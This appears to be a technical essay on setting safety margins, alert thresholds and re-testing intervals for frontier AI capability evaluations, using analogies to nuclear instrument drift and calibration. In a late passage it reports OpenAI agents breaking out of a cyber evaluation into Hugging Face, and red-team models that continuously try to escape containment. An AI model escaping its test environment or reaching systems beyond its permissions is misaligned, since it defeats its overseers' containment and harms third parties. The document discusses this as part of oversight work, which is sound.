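In 1986, the NRC closed its review of setpoint drift without adding requirements beyond the industry standard it had already endorsed. It judged the danger very small, partly because plant staff find and correct drift during regular checks. Its other reasons concern plant design and apply less well to AI.

In a serious accident, most of the quantities that trigger a shutdown change fast. If a setpoint has drifted from 162 to 164 bar, rapidly rising pressure passes both values within moments, so the delay hardly matters. AI developers instead take a separate reading of each new model. If that reading falls between the correct threshold and the drifted one, the model triggers no alert, however long it stays in use.

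Reactors also have several instruments for each purpose. The NRC noted that identical instruments under the same conditions can't be expected to drift independently, so a second copy gives little protection against drift. Instruments of different kinds that measure different quantities usually drift independently. For AI, two cyber tests with the same scaffold and token budget are close to identical instruments, since both will understate a strong model's abilities for the same reason. A better second check would be a different kind of evidence, such as a trial in which experts try to carry out an attack with the model's help.

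Using different types of instruments carries its own risk. At Wolsong, the transmitters that drifted were a different type from those in the plant's other shutdown system, so that a single fault couldn't disable both systems. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a plant should use different equipment only if it performs as well as the original or stays within the designers' limits. Similarly, an AI developer who adds a second test for variety has to check its errors as carefully as those of the first.

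## How large should the margin below a capability threshold be?

Developers and regulators call for margins on AI tests, but their published policies mostly leave the size to judgement. By contrast, an engineer who sets a reactor's pressure margin at 3 bar can list the errors the margin has to cover and the size of each.

### Margins in current policies

Google's framework resembles the reactor method most closely. Version 3.1, from April 2026, defines alert thresholds meant to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before its next full assessment. Google calls the gap between the alert threshold and the critical capability level a safety buffer, but doesn't give its size. An alert threshold doesn't have to be a score, since Google may also base it on expert assessments and other information.

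The framework also changed what Google may do after an alert. Under version 2.0, published in February 2025, the company might add assessments if a flagged model was still far from the critical level. Under version 3.1, it may update the alert threshold if it judges the risks acceptable. That is sensible if the full assessment shows that the buffer was larger than necessary. But a company could also raise a threshold merely because a model had crossed it, and outsiders can't tell which has happened without a published number.

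Google explains why the margin should differ between risks. Attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company puts into testing for it, so those tests have to be conservative. For AI research, Google doesn't expect anyone to put in significantly more effort than it does, and it may also judge a model by how much the model has sped up Google's own work. The allowance for weak elicitation could therefore be much smaller for the AI research threshold than for the cyberattack one.

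The European Union's Code of Practice is more specific about what a margin has to cover. The text, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), requires signatories to include an "appropriate" safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't give a number. The margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

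Developers must give details of their margins to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, before they put a model on the market. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. The Code requires them to publish only summaries, and only where necessary, so a developer could give the regulator a number that the public never sees. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A developer that has made this estimate has much of what it needs to allow for capability growth between tests.

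OpenAI and Anthropic publish some numbers for capability thresholds. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic has used a doubling in the pace of its research as a threshold. These numbers don't specify how far below a threshold a tester should act. At OpenAI, that margin depends largely on how the Safety Advisory Group interprets the evidence.

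METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models lag behind the most advanced ones, shows how a company could publish its margin. For each test, the company would publish its best estimate of what a model at the capability threshold would score, along with a lower score, the early threshold, under which the company is confident that a model hasn't reached the capability threshold. The margin is the difference between the two. METR leaves the scores blank for each company to fill in, but its reference values give some idea of the scale. On a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, human experts score 79% and GPT-4o scores 57.4%. The template sets its early thresholds significantly below both, which would put this one more than 21 points below the experts' score.

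In December 2025 SaferAI scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google 20%, with a median of 18% and a low of 8% for Cohere. On the part that covers risk limits and thresholds, the median was 17%, and a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would still reach only 39%. No company had justified in advance the claim that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk within a stated limit.

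These scores measure what companies have written down, so a careful company with a vague policy scores badly. They also involve judgement, and SaferAI had helped write the policy that came third, from the Emirati company G42. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that SaferAI had scored. Still, low marks for thresholds across twelve companies are good evidence that an outsider can't work out the margins from the published policies.

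### Completing the 100-task example

A framework document from METR (2025) ties safety margins to the level of uncertainty. The 100-task cyber test shows what that involves. As before, the capability threshold corresponds to 60 tasks under the strongest conditions, and the developer tests each model on the cheap version. The other inputs are illustrative:

- Random error has a standard deviation of 5 points from the choice of tasks, 3 from the pairing of model and scaffold, and 2 from variation between runs.
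- The cheap test understates what a model can do by 12 points.
- The developer's models improve by 2 points a month, and the next test is three months away.

The random errors are independent, so they combine by squares:

√(5² + 3² + 2²) = √38 ≈ 6.2 points

Only an unluckily low score can hide a dangerous model, so the developer needs a one-sided limit. For 95% confidence it multiplies by 1.645, which gives 10.1 points. The shortfall of 12 points and the growth of 6 points both push in a known direction, so they are added directly:

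margin = 10.1 + 12 + 6 ≈ 28 points

alert threshold = 60 − 28 = 32 tasks

The right number is 32 because it lets the developer catch 95% of models that will reach 60 tasks under the strongest conditions just before the next test. Such a model would solve 54 tasks under those conditions today. It averages 42 on the cheap test, and bad luck takes its score below 32 about one time in twenty.

If the developer combined all three parts by squares, the margin would be much smaller:

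√(10.1² + 12² + 6²) ≈ 17 points

This would put the alert threshold at about 43 tasks. But the model the developer needs to catch averages only 42, so the test would miss it more than half the time. Combining the shortfall and the growth by their squares is wrong here because they push in the same direction and can't be expected to offset each other. A threshold of 43 is close to what the developer could justify if the cheap test had no shortfall.

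The shortfall differs between models, and 12 points may be only the average. The variation around that average is random, so it can be combined with the other random errors using squares, but the average still has to be added directly.

### What would make the margin smaller

The next table varies the inputs. The last column shows how many months of warning the alert would give on average before a developer's models reach the capability threshold, if the models improve steadily and have the average shortfall. The warning needs to be at least as long as the interval between tests, and any extra warning means the alert goes off earlier than necessary.

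| Inputs | Margin (points) | Alert threshold (% of tasks) | Average warning (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 28 | 32 | 8 |
| 400 tasks instead of 100 | 25 | 35 | 7 |
| Shortfall of 6 points | 22 | 38 | 8 |
| Next test after one month | 24 | 36 | 6 |
| Growth of 4 points a month | 34 | 26 | 6 |
| 99% confidence | 32 | 28 | 10 |
| Shortfall averages 12 but varies by 11 | 39 | 21 | 13 |
| The same, with 400 tasks | 38 | 22 | 13 |
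| Shortfall averages 6 and varies by 5.5 | 26 | 34 | 10 |

The size of the margin depends most on how much the shortfall varies between models. A standard deviation of 11 points, roughly the spread on FrontierMath, adds more than 10 points to the margin and five months to the warning. The random errors that statisticians usually report are minor by comparison. Quadrupling the number of tasks shrinks the margin by 3 points if every model has the same shortfall, but by only about 1 point when it varies this much.

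Better elicitation helps mainly when it makes the shortfall more uniform across models. Halving a shortfall that is the same for every model raises both the alert threshold and the scores by 6 points, so the alert goes off at the same time as before. In the table's last row, where the shortfall is both smaller and less variable, the threshold is 13 points higher but scores are only 6 points higher, which cuts unnecessary warning by about three and a half months. A developer that can afford either more tasks or better elicitation, but not both, should usually choose elicitation, unless it already knows that the shortfall hardly varies.

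The table treats the average shortfall and its variation as known. If the developer has measured them on only six models, the multiplier for the variation rises from 1.645 to the 95/95 value of 3.7. The allowance for variation becomes about 41 points, or 42 when combined with the other random errors. The total margin is then 60 points, which puts the alert threshold at zero. With so little evidence about elicitation, the cheap test can't clear any model at that standard, so the developer has to run the expensive one.

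The Code's mention of past accuracy suggests a way to check the margin once a developer has used it for a while. Each time the developer clears a model, it can record the highest score that the model should reach before the next test, allowing for the margin. It can then compare this limit with the best score anyone obtains in that period. If the margins are right, about one model in twenty will exceed its limit. Three or more out of ten would do so by chance only about 1% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence that the margins are too small. Two or more would do so about 9% of the time, so two would be weak evidence. The comparison is useful only if somebody keeps trying to get higher scores from the cleared models, because otherwise the best score will stay low whether or not the margins are right.

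### A numerical guard band for a navigation system

Engineers in Germany have published a numerical guard band for a very different kind of AI system, one that recognises places in an underground mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. Satellite navigation doesn't work in these mines, but small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field can show where a person is. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models for this task and tested them unchanged 34 months later, with a newer phone carried by a person whose recordings had not been used in training.

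By then only 42 of the 95 location classes in the training data were still accessible. A model that predicted one of the other 53 would send the user to a place that had to be wrong. Random guessing would produce this error 53/95 = 55.8% of the time. Platte and colleagues set the ceiling at half that rate, 27.9%, citing JCGM 106, the metrologists' guide to guard bands. A system may go into use only if the 95% quantile of its error rate over repeated trainings, not just the average, stays below the ceiling.

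This shows that a developer can publish a numerical margin, the reference level it starts from and a rule for applying it. The size of the margin is harder to defend because halving the chance rate is a convention, whereas an inspector who follows JCGM 106 would normally relate the guard band to measurement uncertainty. A model that points to an impossible place a quarter of the time would pass this part of the test, which may be too lenient for a rescue.

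Platte and colleagues also require a model's precision to exceed a multiple of chance, and they acknowledge that this criterion has no guard band. They apply it to the 5% quantile over repeated trainings. In one example, training sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed badly. The average precision passed easily, but the 5% quantile was less than a tenth of the chance level. An AI developer who added the average elicitation gain to a score and ignored the variation between models would make a mistake similar to judging that set-up by its average.

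### How much worse is a missed crossing than a false alarm?

The calculation used 95% confidence because engineers often do, but the choice implies a judgement about costs. Suppose that failing to act on a dangerous model is *L* times as costly as acting on a harmless one, and that the model has probability *p* of crossing the threshold before the next test. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss is larger than that of a false alarm:

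*pL* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 1 / (1 + *L*)

If the developer knows nothing about the model except its score, acting whenever the chance of a crossing exceeds 5% corresponds to *L* = 19. The 32-task threshold therefore implies that a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer who thought a miss 100 times as bad would set the threshold at 28 tasks, and one who thought it 1,000 times as bad would choose 23.

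For a model that might help to kill thousands of people, an *L* of 19 seems low. But raising *L* from 19 to 1,000 moves the threshold by only 9 points, while raising the assumed shortfall from 12 points to 24 moves it by 12. A disagreement about elicitation may therefore separate people's thresholds more than a sharp disagreement about how cautious to be. The calculation is also least reliable when the probability of a miss is low, because a few very large elicitation gains would make a miss more likely than a normal distribution implies.

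### The case for wide and narrow margins

Those rare gains are the main argument for a wide margin. GPT-6 Astra's scores on two harnesses differed by 35.9 points at maximum effort, more than the 28-point margin in the example. The tests are different, so the numbers don't transfer directly. But to cover a gain of that size on the cyber test, a developer would need a margin of about 52 points, which would put the alert threshold at 8 tasks. Many models that pose no danger would solve that many, so the developer would learn almost nothing from the alert.

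The drawback of a wide margin is easier to see. In the basic example, the alert goes off eight months before the developer's models reach the capability threshold. If the developer restricts access from that point, customers and defenders lose eight months of full use. Three of those months come from the wait until the next test and five from random error. The correction for the shortfall adds no months if it is accurate. But if the true shortfall is only 4 points, the alert comes 12 months early. If it is 24 points, the alert comes only two months early, and the model can cross the threshold before the next test.

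Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes a dangerous model more likely to be missed. A harmless model that would solve 45 tasks today under the strongest conditions, and 51 by the next test, averages 33 on the cheap test. It sets off an alert more than half the time with a threshold of 32, and about 5% of the time with a threshold of 43. For the dangerous model that averages 42, the same change lowers the chance of an alert from 95% to about 42%.

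People may also stop taking an alert seriously if nearly every model sets it off. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, named specific capability thresholds in a draft of its policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and that the final policy, released in August, omitted them. This doesn't prove that Grok 4's results were the reason, but a threshold gives little protection, however wide its margin, if the company can drop it once a model exceeds it. The same study found that several companies had weakened their commitments without explaining why.

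A developer can keep a threshold credible by requiring evidence before changing it. Suppose the 12-point shortfall is an average over six models. A seventh scores 36 on the limited test, which sets off the alert, but solves only 40 tasks in a full test, a shortfall of 4 points. Including it lowers the average to about 11 and raises the alert threshold by one task, from 32 to 33. Raising the threshold to 37 to avoid flagging this model would assume that the next model will be just as easy to elicit. If the developer publishes the old threshold, the new one and the measurement behind the change, outsiders can check whether it updated the average or raised the threshold to clear this model.

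Much of the disagreement about how wide the margin should be depends on what an alert leads to. If it leads straight to restrictions, eight months is a long time. If it leads to a full test with the best scaffold and a large token budget, the only cost of a false alarm is the cost of that test. In the example, a full test has no shortfall, so its margin is about 16 points and its threshold is 44 tasks. The harmless model that solves 45 would still narrowly exceed that threshold on average, but one that solves 38 would usually be cleared. The developer can therefore reasonably use a wide margin on the cheap test and a narrower one on the full test, and restrict only models that exceed the full test's threshold.

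This works only if the developer has the time and money to run the full test on every flagged model. A company that plans to release a model next week may be tempted to treat the alert as a formality. Outside testers often get only a few days with a model and may be unable to run the full test. They can still report that the model exceeded the first threshold and that they could not clear the model.

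In April 2026 Google added another way to respond in stages, called tracked capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. They are capability thresholds for lesser harms, with lighter requirements, so they don't replace the margin below a critical level. But a company that already has moderate safeguards in place when a model approaches the critical level loses less from an early alert, and may be more willing to accept a wide margin.

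### Acting when a crossing can't be ruled out

Developers sometimes act as though a model had crossed a capability threshold because they can't show that it hasn't. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against use in making chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold requiring those protections, though it had not established that it had. Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a virtual computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI described this in the system card as a precaution, since it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra for cyberattacks.

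Under the general rule in METR's template, a developer that can't establish reasonably strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability has to put the required safeguards in place or halt development and deployment until it can. A footnote adds that the evidence has to include a safety margin, but the template doesn't specify its size.

In the 100-task example, this rule is the same as the alert threshold. If a model scores 40 on the cheap test, the developer would expect it to solve 58 tasks under the strongest conditions by the time of the next test, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 68. The developer can't rule out a crossing, even though its best estimate is slightly below the threshold of 60. It can rule one out at that confidence level only if the model scores below 32. A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a capability is therefore using a margin, even if it hasn't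 calculated one.

If a developer doesn't state its margin, however, it can be cautious about one model and confident about the next on similar evidence. Anthropic judged that internal use of Claude Mythos 5.2 accelerated its research less than twofold, although the 95% interval around one estimate, 1.88, extended past 2. If that estimate had been its only evidence, the rule it used for Claude Opus 4 would have required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Given the random error implied by that interval, a one-sided 95% alert threshold would be about 1.7.

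Anthropic may have had other evidence that justified its confidence. An interval from one method needn't outweigh everything else a company knows about its own research. But a reader of the two decisions can't tell whether the company had better evidence in the second case or applied a weaker standard. A stated confidence level would have shown which, even if people still disagreed about the evidence.

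Precaution is easiest to defend when the safeguards are narrow. The protections for Claude Opus 4 targeted a small set of weapons topics, so most users had little reason to notice them. Restrictions on cyber abilities affect more people, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. A pause in development affects everyone who would have used the model. The cost ratio *L* therefore differs by response, and a developer could reasonably apply a narrow filter at 28 tasks and wait until 32 to restrict access more broadly.

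A developer also needs to say in advance what evidence would end the precaution. In the example, that could be a score below 44 on the full test. But the precaution might soon be needed again, because models that solve 40 tasks today and 2 more each month will reach 44 in two months. If the safeguards are easy to maintain, the developer may do better to leave them on than to keep trying to prove that it doesn't need them yet.

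## How often should a model be re-tested and a threshold reset?

The 28-point margin in the cyber example covers three months of growth at 2 points a month. If the developer tests less often, or its models improve faster, a model can cross the capability threshold between two tests without setting off an alert. Google and Anthropic used to publish how often they would test their models, but have since replaced those intervals with more flexible rules.

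### Intervals in company policies and the EU Code

In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Effective compute combines the computing used in training with improvements in algorithms, so a training method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the computing. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. Google DeepMind also planned a safety buffer to cover the gap between rounds of testing.

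Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set two similar triggers. It called for a full assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested one, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. The company counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure their effect. It aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

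Faster progress shortens the time between tests triggered by compute growth, but not between tests on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months and a sixfold increase takes 9.8. If the rate of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, those increases would take 3.8 and 4.9 months. A six-month rule would therefore prompt a test sooner than the fourfold rule at the slower rate and later at the faster one.

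Neither company kept its intervals. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) said only that the laboratory intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might be exceptionally more capable than their predecessors. Under version 3.1, from April 2026, Google normally runs a full assessment before first releasing a new model outside the company. After later rounds of training, it checks whether the new version is materially more capable, using evidence such as model size and general benchmark scores. It repeats the full assessment only if the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

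Google compares each model version with the last one it fully assessed. This is better than comparing it with the previous version, which could make ten updates that each added 2 points all look too small to matter. But the rule sets no maximum interval between full assessments, and outsiders can't judge whether Google's alert thresholds are low enough without knowing when the next one will happen. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds the new process easier to understand but still dependent on Google's internal judgement.

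Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has analysed publicly. That determination may come long after staff begin using the model.

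A schedule for reports also doesn't set a schedule for tests. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so readers don't know which tests the next report will contain.

OpenAI links its reviews to who can use a model. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. The company evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage. The reviews come just before a mistake would become more serious, but a model can then stay in public use for a year while scaffolds improve and prices fall. OpenAI says its risk assessment may continue after release, using monitoring and incident investigations, which leaves the timing open.

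The European Union's Code of Practice combines a schedule with triggers. Signatories must send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update in some cases, for instance if the model hasn't changed or if they will release a more capable one within a month. They must also update the report whenever they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the risk. This second duty matters for models that haven't changed, because a better scaffold can still improve their performance.

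### Trading the interval against the margin

In the cyber example, random error and the elicitation shortfall take up about 22 points of the margin whatever the schedule. Growth adds 2 points for each month until the next test:

margin = 22.1 + 2 × months until the next test

A developer that wants a margin of no more than 25 points can therefore wait only about 1.4 months between tests.

For a threshold stated as a time horizon, growth multiplies the score instead of adding to it. Suppose the capability threshold is a horizon of 40 hours and horizons double every four months. The alert point that allows for growth is then

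40 / 2^(months until the next test / 4)

| Months between tests | Margin on cyber test (points) | Alert threshold on cyber test (tasks) | Alert point for a 40-hour horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 36 | 34 |
| 3 | 28 | 32 | 24 |
| 6 | 34 | 26 | 14 |
| 12 | 46 | 14 | 5 |

The figures in the last column allow only for growth. Allowing for random error as large as METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol would lower them considerably. The test also has to be reliable at the alert point. METR's May 2026 suite was unreliable above 16 hours, so a developer using it could not have relied on a 24-hour alert point, even with tests every three months.

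Testing more often brings diminishing gains. Moving from yearly to six-monthly tests raises the cyber threshold by 12 tasks, but moving from three-monthly to monthly raises it by only 4, and no schedule can bring the margin below 22 points. Each extra test also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of setting off the alert on each test, the chance of at least one false alarm over three independent tests is 14%. The increase is smaller if the tests use the same tasks, because part of the random error is then the same each time.

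The developer doesn't need one interval for every model, because the score can set the date of the next test:

months until the next test = (37.9 − score) / 2

A model that solves 20 tasks could go about nine months before the full test, one that solves 32 about three months, and one that solves 36 only one month. A model that solves 38 or more needs the full test now. An estimate of growth may not hold for nine months, so the developer should also set a maximum interval. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision for a model barely below a threshold: the executive responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place.

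A released model that the developer has stopped training improves only through better elicitation. If new scaffolds add 3 points every six months, the 6-point allowance for growth lasts a year. The same allowance lasts three months for models still in training, which gain 2 points a month. The developer can reasonably put the two on different schedules, provided it keeps re-testing the released model.

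### When the growth rate changes

All these schedules depend on an estimate of how fast models improve, and that estimate can change quickly. In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks frontier models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded both trends.

Suppose a developer with a 40-hour capability threshold had relied on the first growth estimate and tested every six months. Allowing only for growth between tests, it would have set its alert point at about 24 hours. At the revised rate, a model just below that point would have reached 40 hours after three and a half months and 58 hours by the next test.

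Part of the Institute's revision may be due to chance, because a handful of frontier models determine the trend and one unusually strong release can shorten the estimated doubling time considerably. A developer should still plan for the faster rate until there is enough data to rule it out. If that rate turns out to be wrong, the developer will have tested too early, which is much less harmful than failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold.

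If the doubling time halves, the interval between tests must also halve to keep the same alert point. An alert point of 24 hours suits tests every six months when the doubling time is 8 months, and tests every three months when it is 4 months. A company whose models double the pace of its own research would therefore have to test twice as often.

### Learning the interval from past results

Calibration laboratories also have to choose an interval before they know how fast a new instrument will drift. Their usual guide is ILAC-G24 / OIML D 10, issued jointly by the international bodies for laboratory accreditation and legal metrology. Under the guide, a laboratory starts with an informed estimate and then revises the interval using the instrument's record.

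In the simplest method, called the staircase, the laboratory lengthens the interval between calibrations if the instrument's error is well within the permitted limit, for instance within 80% of it, and shortens the interval if the error exceeds the limit.

The AI developer can apply the same rule to growth. It allowed for 6 points of growth over three months. If its newest model has gained 9 points in those three months, growth is 3 points a month, and the allowance covers only two months. If the gain is 4 points, which is less than 80% of the allowance, the developer could use a longer interval under the staircase method.

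One such result is weak evidence, though. Using the same tasks in both tests cancels most of the error from the choice of tasks, but scores still vary between runs and between pairings of model and scaffold. In the example, this variation leaves a standard error of about 5 points on the difference between two scores, so a measured gain of 4 points could easily be a true gain of 9. It is safer to shorten the interval after one bad result and lengthen it only after several good ones.

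The guide also lets laboratories count hours of use instead of calendar time for instruments that wear out with use. Google DeepMind and Anthropic used effective compute in a similar way. Another method is to check a few critical readings often and send the instrument for full calibration only if one of them is off. An AI developer could run 20 of its 100 tasks every month with the best publicly available scaffold, and run the next full test early if the score jumps.

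Automation makes such checks practical. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance", shortly after reports that it had significantly shortened its safety reviews. But in a quick check with 20 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error from the choice of tasks alone is 11 percentage points. The developer can use such a check to notice a change, but still needs the longer test to clear a model.

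Past results predict future results less reliably for AI models than for instruments, so the developer should return to a short re-testing interval when it changes its training method, even if the last few results would have justified a long one.

### Events that should bring a test forward

The EU Code lists changes that can require an updated report, including further training, new tools, more inference compute, new kinds of use and serious incidents. If the developer makes the change itself, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model in the European market.

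The developer can judge how urgent an event is by how much of the growth allowance it might use up. In the earlier example, each doubling of the token budget let the model solve about six more tasks. If the price of tokens halved, an attacker could buy twice as many with the same money, which could use up the whole 6-point allowance at once. The developer should test again whenever an attacker can afford twice the token budget that the developer assumed.

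The effect of a new scaffold is harder to predict without trying it, as GPT-6 Astra's results on two harnesses showed. Running the model on a sample of tasks soon after a popular scaffold comes out would usually show whether a full test is urgent. A developer can test the model before releasing further training or new tools, but customers who train the model themselves or connect their own tools don't have to tell anyone.

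An incident can also show that the developer was relying on a false assumption. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says this showed why it should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. It has since restructured its internal research systems, and teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape from them or reach the internet. This test is less likely to go out of date than a fixed list of known escape methods, because the attackers improve along with the company's models.

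### An alarm set by Cantelli's inequality

Deployment data can also trigger a test. Suppose reviewers examine the same number of randomly chosen conversations each week. On average they find 40 in which the model gave real help with an attack, with a standard deviation of 8. The developer wants an alarm for when the weekly count rises, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in an ordinary week.

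If the weekly counts followed a normal distribution, the developer could set the alarm 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at about 53. But they may not, because one group of attackers can produce a burst of cases. Cantelli's inequality gives a limit that holds for any distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. The chance of a result at least *k* standard deviations above the mean is at most

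1 / (1 + *k*²)

Setting this to 5% gives *k* = √19 ≈ 4.4, which puts the alarm at 75 cases. For a 1% limit, *k* is about 9.9 and the alarm is at 120.

This protection makes the alarm more likely to miss real changes. Suppose misuse rises by half, to an average of 60 cases a week, and the counts are normally distributed with the same standard deviation as before. An alarm set at 53 would go off in about four weeks out of five, but one set at 75 would go off in only about one week in 30.

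Averaging the counts over four weeks makes the rise easier to detect. If the weeks are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 4, the Cantelli alarm threshold falls to about 57, and the alarm catches the rise about three times in four. An attack campaign lasting several weeks would make the counts less independent and the threshold less reliable.

The developer also has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from past weeks, and both can change as the product gains users. A genuine alarm gives the developer a reason to rerun the cyber test with current scaffolds, but it doesn't show that the model has become more capable, since more attackers may have started using it. A month without an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm, because reviewers can count only the misuse they recognise.

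### Recalibrating a threshold or loosening a rule

Recalibration keeps the alert at the same level of ability. Loosening the rule lets a more capable model through or requires less of a model that crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer revises its cyber test and raises the alert threshold from 32 tasks to 38. This is recalibration if frozen reference models near the threshold also solve about 6 more tasks on the new version. If their scores haven't changed, the developer has loosened the rule unless it has other evidence to support the increase, such as a smaller elicitation shortfall.

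A rule can become looser even if its threshold stays the same. If the developer goes from testing every three months to every six and leaves the threshold at 32 instead of lowering it to 26, the margin no longer covers growth between tests.

Changes in wording are harder to judge. Google's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has changed at least twice. In 2024 it covered a model that "could" significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In February 2025 it covered a model that can substantially accelerate AI progress, or has done so, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The April 2026 version covers a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates", and gives no multiple or period.

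The first two numbers aren't directly comparable, because algorithmic progress is only one part of AI progress. But the latest wording seems looser in one respect, since it doesn't cover a model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so. It also lets the threshold drift, because if "historical rates" come to include recent years of fast progress, a model will have to produce a larger acceleration to count.

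Anthropic changed its rule more openly in February 2026. Under its 2024 policy, if the company couldn't implement the required safeguards, it would restrict deployment of the model and pause training of any model at least as capable. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

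Whatever its merits, this change loosened the rule, because it altered what Anthropic has to do after a model crosses a threshold. Better measurement could not have justified it. Anthropic instead argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it concedes that this has not yet happened. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite says that they had pushed for it for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. That long preparation makes it less likely that a single test result prompted the change, though the company could have anticipated such a result.

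Critics object that the new policy binds Anthropic to very little. The commentator thezvi calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company says the goals in its new safety roadmap are not hard commitments, although Anthropic also says that missing them would reflect poorly on it. The two sides disagree largely about whether a company that paused alone would make the world safer, a question that can't be settled with test records.

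The level of ability at which Anthropic acts has also changed. In the 2024 policy, a model reached the threshold for automated AI research if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. By July 2026, it had to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Under both versions, a model can also reach the threshold by causing a dramatic acceleration of progress, which the later version defines as a doubling. That definition makes the acceleration criterion easier to check, but the other criterion is now much harder to meet.

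To tell recalibration from loosening, an outsider would need:

- the old and new thresholds, with their dates and the versions of the test, scaffold and analysis behind them;
- the scores of frozen reference models on both versions of the test, under the same conditions;
- the testing interval and growth rate that the margin assumed, and the growth that the next test found;
- the scores of the developer's newest models that it already had when somebody first proposed the change, and the date of that proposal;
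- what the old rule would have required for those models.

The last item is probably the most useful. If the old rule would have restricted a model that the new one clears, the developer has to show that the test or the evidence about elicitation changed enough to explain the difference.

Anthropic publishes some of these records. It describes each change to its policy in a dated log and keeps past versions of its safety roadmap online. In April 2026, for example, it recorded that it had launched a set of ambitious research projects as planned and had replaced that goal with more detailed ones. The entry shows that the company dropped the old goal because it had met it. Readers can't check a threshold in the same way from a log of wording changes, because the log doesn't include the scores.

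The policy also provides for two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. A full review of a Risk Report is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers would need to judge its conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Changing a threshold doesn't by itself require either review.
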